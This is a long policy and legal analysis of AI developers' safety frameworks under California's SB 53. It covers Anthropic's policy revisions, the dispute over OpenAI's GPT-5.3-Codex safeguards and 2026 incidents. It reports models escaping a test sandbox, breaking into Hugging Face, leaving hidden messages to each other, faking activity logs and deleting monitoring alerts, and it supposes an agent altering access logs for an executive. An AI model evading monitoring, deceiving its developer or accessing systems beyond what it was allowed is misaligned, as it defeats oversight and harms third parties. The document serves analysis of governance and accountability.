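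A promise about which attackers a company can stop falls somewhere in between. Because Anthropic's voluntary policy named corporate espionage teams, its critic could argue that this included teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic was probably failing to meet the standard. The critic could only say "probably" in the title, because an outsider can't test a laboratory's defences.

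xAI gave outsiders something easier to test in December 2025, when it claimed that its security was "sufficient" to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. A single successful theft by a criminal gang would have disproved that. In June it replaced the claim with the promise to maintain a Security Goal. The list of attackers in the new version is longer, and it adds insiders and states, which looks like an improvement. But xAI can now keep its promise by keeping and reviewing a document, even if someone steals the weights.

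Outsiders can sometimes establish a breach from a company's own publications. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, published in The Information, reports that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and broke it soon afterwards by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, according to company documents. This kind of check is possible because a release is public. Since copying a file inside a company is not, proving a breach of the rules on weights would usually require a witness as well as a clear rule.

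### Why companies write vaguely

A company that makes a precise promise can be penalized for breaking it and must explain publicly if it changes it, and SB 53 does not reward the precision. Ambiguous wording can also help a company answer an accusation that it broke a promise. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own safety framework, OpenAI replied that the wording in question was ambiguous, Fortune reported.

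Companies have better reasons for withholding details of their security. Details can help a thief, and security measures go out of date. Google DeepMind expects its concrete measures for each level "to evolve substantially". A company that named every tool in its framework would have to amend it constantly, and readers would struggle to pick out the changes that mattered.

These reasons explain missing details about servers and software better than they explain a missing number of approvers. They also don't explain why xAI's June framework dropped the December version's limits on how its models behave. The December version allowed the release of a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half the cases of a test of honesty under pressure. The second limit was generous, but anyone with the test results could have checked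 it. Removing both limits is surely a material modification, for which SB 53 requires a published justification. The June framework doesn't include one, though the act doesn't require a company to put its reasons there.

xAI's June framework also contains a sentence that appears word for word in OpenAI's framework from a month earlier. In deciding whether to accept a risk, both companies "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". Borrowing a competitor's wording is common in legal drafting and usually safe, because a regulator who challenges one company's sentence has to challenge the other's too. But while OpenAI sets out its tiers over several pages, xAI never sets out any, so the sentence commits xAI to reviewing tiers that its framework doesn't contain.

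Meta's criteria for releasing a model show that a company can publish specific figures. On one test of dangerous biology questions, they include a safe response at least 80% of the time, and 40% when the questioner uses typical tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta offers these figures as an illustration and may change them. Its passage on protecting weights has nothing comparable, although a requirement for two approvers would be much simpler to publish.

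Specific wording also helps whistleblowers, and the state largely depends on them to learn when a company breaks its own rules. An engineer who sees an executive copy weights alone can check this against a rule that "two people approve every copy". If the framework promises only "access controls", she can't be sure she has seen a violation.

#### New York's wording and the customers' auditors

From January 2027, New York's law will require large frontier developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. xAI's passage looks vulnerable under that standard because xAI promises a Security Goal without stating it, and "role-based access controls" without listing the roles. OpenAI names more controls, but the Attorney General could ask which of them apply to unreleased weights and whether multi-party approval is mandatory.

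A company that thought publishing more detail would endanger its security could write the full rule and redact the parts a thief could use. A precise rule with redactions would be more useful than a vague one published in full, because the company would probably have to follow the redacted text and an investigator could later obtain it. The company would also find it harder to loosen the rule quietly, since a change to the redacted text would still be a change to the framework.

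Business customers also put pressure on developers, often by asking for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests whether a supplier's security controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI and xAI both cite these evaluations in their frameworks. An auditor who samples access logs might notice a skipped approval, which a state agency is unlikely to do. But SOC 2 audits test the controls a company describes to its auditor, and customers mostly want to know that their own data is safe. xAI follows its few lines on weights with a separate paragraph on protecting "personal data and user content". The audit may never cover the weights of an unreleased model, and suppliers usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

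## Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy in 2025 and 2026

A company with a vaguely worded framework can weaken its security without changing the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was specific enough in 2025 that the company had to revise it to lower its requirements, and it published each revision with a date and a reason. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders its security standard had to protect against. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind.

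### The ASL-3 security standard and the cost of missing it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, matched dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards. Every model had to meet ASL-2, a baseline meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 security standard once it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, or could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

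Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the model weights. This meant modelling the threats, restricting and monitoring access to the weights, securing the software supply chain and planning independent tests by expert attackers. Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard, and had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

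If Anthropic fell short of the ASL-3 standard, the policy let it use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If none were adequate, it had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until it met the standard. Changing the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop therefore also changed when Anthropic had to pause training.

### The insider footnote of May 2025

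That list included "internal employees", qualified by a footnote. In version 2.1's footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May, kept employees on the list but rewrote the footnote. Anthropic now promised to address only "basic insider risk". The standard no longer covered "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had access to "systems that process model weights" or could request it for a limited time. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the use of ASL-3 as anticipatory, because new models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

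The part about state-compromised insiders changed little, because the main text already excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic through insiders. The larger change concerned employees acting for themselves. The old promise covered an engineer with access to the weights who decided to sell a copy, but the new one did not. The same is probably true of a chief executive, who can presumably request access to any system in the company.

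Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log, which also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). On weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It thought that a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk. On automated research, it was concerned about sabotage by the AI system itself.

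The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy. It is weaker if the thief posts the weights online, because many people would then have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't patch it as it might patch a jailbreak. Neither argument covers an insider who wants the model for another purpose, such as power or money.

Critics objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees could access "systems that process model weights", a phrase the policy doesn't define. Anthropic's rule was to follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, so the chief executive could help decide who counted as a sophisticated insider.

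The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" but also posted a notice dated 14 May that set out the old and new exclusions. The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because Anthropic's published reasons are about which threats matter and don't address whether it could have met the old wording by 22 May.

Anthropic may not have loosened any control in practice. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans to end persistent, high-privilege access to model weights and to grant temporary access only with a justification and an employee's approval. Its May 2025 report described two-party authorisation as part of ASL-3. These controls restrict some of the insiders the footnote excludes. But after the change, Anthropic could have dropped a control aimed only at those insiders and still met its standard.

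#### Who approved it

Both 2025 versions had the same amendment procedure Anthropic has now, so the board had to approve the change after consulting the Trust. The change log records reasons but no votes, so outsiders can't tell whether any director objected.

Anthropic had also promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". The notice and the new version carry the same date, so the public had a few hours' warning at most. Anthropic has since reworded the promise so that same-day publication clearly satisfies it.

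### What SB 53 would have required in May 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, more than four months after the change. Suppose the act had already been in force and this policy had been Anthropic's framework under it.

The change would still have been lawful, because SB 53 lets a company choose which insiders it tries to stop, and version 2.2 still covered some of them.

Anthropic would have had to decide whether the modification was material. If it had concluded that a "minor revision" was not material, it would have published no justification. A court considering the question should have disagreed, because the new footnote excluded the people best placed to steal the weights.

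For a material modification, the act would have given Anthropic 30 days to publish the new text, until 13 June, which was 22 days after the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published it on the day it took effect and pointed readers to the change log for details. The act wouldn't have required a better explanation.

The release of Claude Opus 4 might have forced Anthropic to be more open about the change. By 22 May, it would have had to publish a transparency report on the model, including the steps it had taken to meet its framework. Announcing that it met ASL-3 without mentioning that it had just narrowed the standard could have been misleading.

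SB 53 would also have made the amendment procedure binding. But if the board approved the change, an employee would have had no breach to report, even if the decision was unwise.

### Version 3 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could continue training if it met the ASL-3 security standard, even if it had not yet met the separate standard for preventing misuse by customers.

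Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that duty on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them.

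The policy still contains conditional promises to delay development. In the current wording, they apply to "highly capable" models, which cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither promise applies if only some of the competitors with such models have contained the risk.

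The amendment procedure was the same as in 2025. Anthropic (2026) published its reasoning on the day the new version took effect. The policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

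This is a serious argument, but the old policy already allowed for the problem. According to a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. Pausing was therefore the default, with an exception for a reckless competitor, whereas version 3 lets Anthropic continue by default and requires it to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals.

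The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from a careless rival, Anthropic's security may do little to reduce the total risk. But an executive who wants to misuse Anthropic's newest model needs access to Anthropic's systems, and a rival's poor security doesn't make that access easier to get.

#### Restraining the chief executive

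Version 3 is the first to include the chief executive among the people a company may need to restrain. For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO".

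That passage is in the column of industry-wide recommendations. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to centralise the logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour, including by human insiders. This would make it harder for an executive to copy weights unnoticed. But detection doesn't by itself prevent copying, and the policy doesn't name anyone who would have to act on an alert about the chief executive.

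On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated a day earlier and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will discuss whether it has crossed such thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by about February 2027 and should indicate whether Anthropic thinks it can restrain its own chief executive.

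### Which document SB 53 covered

SB 53 was in force when Anthropic adopted version 3 in February, but the 30-day rule applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published on 19 December 2025. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) described the framework as the first such plan from a major technology company. Version 3 leaves SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", so the document Anthropic changed in February was almost certainly outside the act.

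California could cite version 3's statement that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". It could also argue that a company shouldn't be able to exempt its main safety rules from the act by calling a different document its framework. But the act requires a company to write a framework, and Anthropic had written one, so treating the voluntary policy as a second framework would be a bold reading of the act.

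The rule would still have applied if Anthropic had materially changed the compliance framework at the same time, but its notice of version 3 doesn't mention any such change. California could have enforced the promise to pause only if the compliance framework contained it. In that case, Anthropic would have needed to amend that framework too, and publish a justification, before it could safely ignore the promise.

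Even if Anthropic's voluntary policy had been its statutory framework under SB 53, the company would have met the deadline with 30 days to spare. It abandoned the promise openly, and the law would have required nothing more.

### Revisions since February 2026

Several later changes gave people outside the executive team more information or more power, while others went the other way.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect |
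|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic publishes a new policy on reporting breaches, with more channels for staff | Easier to report a breach |
| 2 April (version 3.1) | The policy confirms that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | No new duty |
| 29 April (version 3.2) | The Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
| 26 May (version 3.3) | Anthropic rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | The threshold looks harder to reach |
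| 8 July (version 3.4) | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, receive unredacted Risk Reports | Better secrecy, fewer informed readers |

The May change matters for security because Anthropic recommends that models crossing this threshold have roughly RAND's SL4 security, which protects against routine operations by leading state hackers. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team. Now it must be able to replace scarce expertise that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording is more precise, but a model could plausibly cross the old threshold without crossing the new one.

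Anthropic said it made the July change because some information was sensitive enough to need tighter compartmentalisation as the company grew. That is sound security practice, but employees who can't read the full description of a safeguard are less likely to notice if it is removed. Anthropic still gives all regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted version, and the July revision requires it to disclose each redaction in the public version.

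The current policy also requires some disclosures that SB 53 doesn't. Each Risk Report must describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the last report, including temporary departures from the safeguards it had described. If Anthropic suspended an approval rule for a week and then restored it, the next report should include the suspension if the company considered it noteworthy, though that report could be six months away. SB 53 requires publication only when the framework itself changes. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. California receives only confidential summaries on internal use.

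*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review that METR published on 5 November, partly disagreed with Anthropic. The reviewers, who saw a private version of the August report and other confidential data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

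If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But the board need only consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove this requirement without the Trust's approval.

In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's measures "voluntary actions". Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still shows version 3.4 as the latest, so the company appears not to have written the pause into its policy and could presumably resume releases without amending it.

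Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

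## The complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can carry out long computing tasks. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for such a model, and had therefore violated SB 53. Unlike Anthropic, which changed its published rules before acting on the new ones, OpenAI was accused of not following a rule it had left in place. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case might become the first test of the act.

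The complaint is about protection against the model itself, not access to its weights. But an executive accused of breaking an access rule could make a similar defense by arguing about what the rule meant.

### The disputed sentence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this category. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But OpenAI could not rule it out, because the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

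OpenAI promised in the framework to secure the weights of a model at this level to a High standard and to guard against misuse by customers. It also promised to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive staff or sabotage research. If it is also good at hacking, it might get around the systems meant to contain and monitor it.

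The Midas Project read the sentence literally. OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity but did not appear to have implemented the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had already given this reading of the safeguard requirement in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

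Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Nolan reported.

### Both readings against the text

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the same table row of the framework as the disputed sentence, but in the column that describes risks. There, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could, together with long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks. The column that lists the required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy.

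OpenAI can argue that the two columns should be read together. Elsewhere in the framework, it says it chooses safeguards by identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If this risk arises only when a model can act alone for a long time, a model that can't do so doesn't need the safeguard.

However, the safeguards column does include other conditions. The safeguards against misuse are for external deployment, and those against misalignment are for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition too, that column was the obvious place to say so.

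A second table in the framework also counts against OpenAI. It covers models with long-range autonomy and suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model is High in any category, including cybersecurity. The disputed sentence would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI could answer that the table lists only "potential" responses, whereas the disputed sentence imposes a firm requirement. That is possible, but it would be odd to write a firmer requirement and leave out long-range autonomy, one of the two conditions that trigger it.

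An appendix creates a further difficulty by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI could use to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient. This suggests that the requirement applies to models whether or not they are autonomous, and that a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it.

OpenAI may have a better defence under the same appendix. It could accept the Midas Project's reading and argue that it met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously. But the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy to support that claim, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust ones. It had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of tasks on a computer's command line.

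The two readings differ on what OpenAI may do when it is unsure whether a model is autonomous. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has to show that a High model lacks autonomy, or protect against misalignment in some other way, before using it widely inside the company. On OpenAI's reading, it can use the model widely unless it concludes that the model is autonomous. The framework's text better supports the Midas Project's reading, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

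### Was the model autonomous, and were there safeguards anyway?

A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Some results in the system card support that view. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. When the model stopped early on Irregular's other challenges, it was often because it asked for hints or gave up, which went against its instructions.

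Other evidence, however, suggests that the model can work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) advertised the model for "long-running tasks". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

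In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. The model was following instructions, since the exercise required it to evade detection, but when OpenAI wrote the framework, it was worried about models being able to get past monitoring.

OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also had no robust way to measure autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy.

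OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it had the disputed safeguards in place. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It could instead point to signs that the model behaved well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but not zero rates of covert deception, similar to those of earlier models. Apollo also scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. Those tests were short and told the model to commit sabotage, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted.

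The remaining factual question is whether OpenAI used the model internally on a "large scale", a term the framework doesn't define. OpenAI would find this hard to deny, because it described the model as "instrumental in creating itself" and its monitoring of internal Codex use as large-scale.

This condition concerns internal use, so any breach happened inside the company, possibly before the public release on 5 February. The release was not itself the alleged failure, though Fortune's account focuses on it. Outsiders could spot a breach because OpenAI published a system card with the release.

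### Failing to comply and misleading the public

The complaint raises two separate questions under SB 53: whether OpenAI followed its framework, and whether it misled the public about following it.

#### The duty to comply

In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act's good-faith exception appears in subdivision (e), which bans false statements. It begins "This subdivision does not apply", so it covers only that subdivision. The duty to comply is in subdivision (a), which has no similar exception. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading and found that OpenAI had not met the requirement, OpenAI would be in breach even if it had sincerely misunderstood its own rule.

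Sincerity could still reduce the penalty, and the Attorney General can decide not to sue over an honest mistake. The ambiguity might help too, because courts are often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. But this argument is less persuasive when the person who broke the rule also wrote it. California could reply that courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, though a court need not treat a framework like a contract.

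OpenAI might also argue that the Preparedness Framework was never the framework SB 53 requires. It dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, and addresses harm on a much larger scale than the law does, such as thousands of deaths. This defence would be risky because the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now designates for SB 53, did not appear until May 2026. Unless OpenAI had designated some other document by February 2026, it would be admitting that it had failed to publish the required framework. In its reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI instead defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework.

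#### The false-statement clause

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If the company had broken its framework, that statement could be misleading.

The good-faith exception would probably protect OpenAI, since it seems designed to cover an honest opinion about a debatable rule when the contrary evidence is disclosed. The framework's text partly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI also published the facts most damaging to its case in the system card, which disclosed that the framework's wording was in doubt, that the company lacked robust tests of autonomy and that its internal monitoring had limits.

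The note in the system card is easier to challenge, because in it OpenAI explains "our intended meaning". That is a claim about what people at the company meant when they wrote the framework in 2025, and old drafts and messages could confirm or contradict it. The claim would be false, and OpenAI would find it hard to show good faith, if those records revealed that staff had always expected the safeguards to apply to every model with High cyber capability, and that the condition about autonomy first came up as the launch approached. No such evidence is public.

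OpenAI might therefore have broken its framework without violating the false-statement clause. The exception would cover its public statements about its safeguards, but it would not excuse OpenAI for lacking those safeguards.

#### A clarification or a change?

If the note changed the rule, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish the new text and a justification. OpenAI called the note a clarification, and only clarifying a framework does not modify it. To decide whether the note changed the rule, a court would first have to decide what the old sentence meant.

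OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by adding the condition about autonomy before it used the model widely. Calvin criticised the company for neither admitting that it had departed from its plan nor updating the plan before the release, and the Midas Project argued that it should have cleared up any ambiguity first. SB 53 would have allowed the change, so OpenAI faces more legal risk for keeping the original wording than it would have faced for deleting it.

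### What happened after February

Nolan reported that the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office could have opened and closed an inquiry without telling anyone. The formal investigation that Bonta's department opened in September followed the cyberattack on Hugging Face, not this complaint. As of late 2026, no court is publicly known to have ruled on the disputed sentence, so the allegation, which OpenAI denies, remains unresolved.

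The question was never confined to one coding tool. OpenAI went on to apply its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

The binding text has also changed, so a watchdog would find it much harder to bring the same complaint today. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines the second of its three tiers of cyber risk in almost the same words as the old High level, but does not require misalignment safeguards for models that reach it. It deals with loss of control separately, in tiers based on a model's autonomy and capacity for deception, and calls most of these tiers "exploratory". It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases". OpenAI had said it would clarify the disputed sentence, but left it out of this document, which is the one SB 53 now enforces.

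OpenAI's stated practice seems to have become stricter. For its later Astra model, OpenAI says it introduced monitoring of everything the model does, including its reasoning, and a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use. It has since begun rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke out of their restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

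### Proving a breach when the company interprets the rule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was among the internal experts who judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them, although the board can reverse those decisions. An executive who wants to use a model can therefore choose the advisers on whether a safeguard applies, and then overrule them.

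SB 53 does not tell courts to defer to a company's reading of its own framework, but the company applies the framework first and holds nearly all the evidence of whether it applied it correctly. To prove its case against OpenAI, California would want the drafts of the 2025 framework, the advisory group's reasons, figures on internal use and the full results of the autonomy tests. OpenAI promised in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so a subpoena should produce some record of them.

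Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, which might give them enough information to report a breach. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, so the law may still protect a whistleblower even if an ambiguous rule makes it harder for the state to win its case.

Larkfield's chief executive could try the same approach with her company's two-officer rule. She could decide that "any copy" had always meant any copy that leaves the company's own data centres, then copy the weights to a private server in one of them. A court might reject her reading, but the state would first have to find out about the copy. OpenAI's interpretation became public because the company released a model and explained its reasoning. She would be copying an unreleased model, and neither state's law would require Larkfield to publish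 her interpretation.

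## OpenAI's 2026 security incidents and the rewriting of its safety rules

The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against a model that might get around OpenAI's monitoring. In June and July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's controls during an internal test and broke into another company's systems. The state office that receives incident reports concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. OpenAI then tightened its security but announced the new rules in blog posts, not in the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

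### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had instructed them to target that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

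About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

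Much of what outsiders know comes from a review that OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, to conduct. The review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs, but the review did not cover that question.

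Over the following weeks, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and Reuters linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

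### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The news site explained that the act covers only a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerous deception by a model.

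That explanation is right about three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to model weights, and no public account of the attack describes anyone taking OpenAI's weights. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The attack resembled conduct covered by the definition of catastrophic risk, since the models evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without a person directing it, but nobody has reported deaths or damage close to $1 billion. The third, loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

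The fourth kind, deception of the developer, requires no injury, and the state's conclusion about it is open to question. Faked activity logs look like good evidence of deception, but the state would have to show that the agents faked them to mislead OpenAI.

In AGORA's copy of the act, the exclusion covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get past its controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the act "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI had designed a test of hacking. It could argue that the test also elicits deception, because hiding one's tracks is part of hacking. But deceiving a practice target is different from deceiving the company that runs the test, and OpenAI did not intend the models to leave the test environment.

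The last condition, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is harder to meet. California could argue that an attack by hundreds of agents on a real company showed that a much more destructive attack had become more likely. OpenAI could answer that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and that stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing 50 deaths. The state has the better argument on the evaluation exclusion, but it is uncertain whether it would win on catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could still disagree with the emergency office.

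The public would have had no right to see a report in any case. OpenAI also had to follow its own framework throughout, so an incident it did not have to report could still be evidence that it had violated the framework.

#### If someone had taken the weights

If an OpenAI employee had stolen a copy of the unreleased model's weights that summer, the weights clause would not have required OpenAI to report it, even if the company knew who had the files. The clause applies only if someone is killed or injured. If the thief later used the model to kill someone, OpenAI would have to report the theft, but too late to prevent that death.

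The other clauses would not help much if a person copies a model's files, because they depend on what the model does. They come closer to applying if the model itself makes the copy.

| Kind of incident | Attack on Hugging Face | Employee copies weights; nobody hurt | Model copies its own weights; nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | No known theft | Not reportable | Not reportable |
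| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm on that scale | Not reportable | Arguable if the weights are worth over $1 billion |
| Loss of control | No known injury | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Not reportable | Reportable if the model deceived the developer and showed increased catastrophic risk |

The $1 billion argument relies on two definitions in the act. "Property" includes intangible property, and a model's unsupervised conduct counts towards catastrophic risk if the same conduct by a human would be theft. A model that stole valuable enough weights might therefore cause catastrophic property loss without hurting anyone. The company would object that it still had the original files and had lost only exclusive control of them, and a court might well agree.

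An executive could also use a model to hide a theft. If Larkfield's chief executive had an AI agent copy the weights and alter the access log, the agent would be deceiving the company's security staff. She would say that the agent had followed its developer's instructions. The state could answer that the developer is the company, not its chief executive, but the state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

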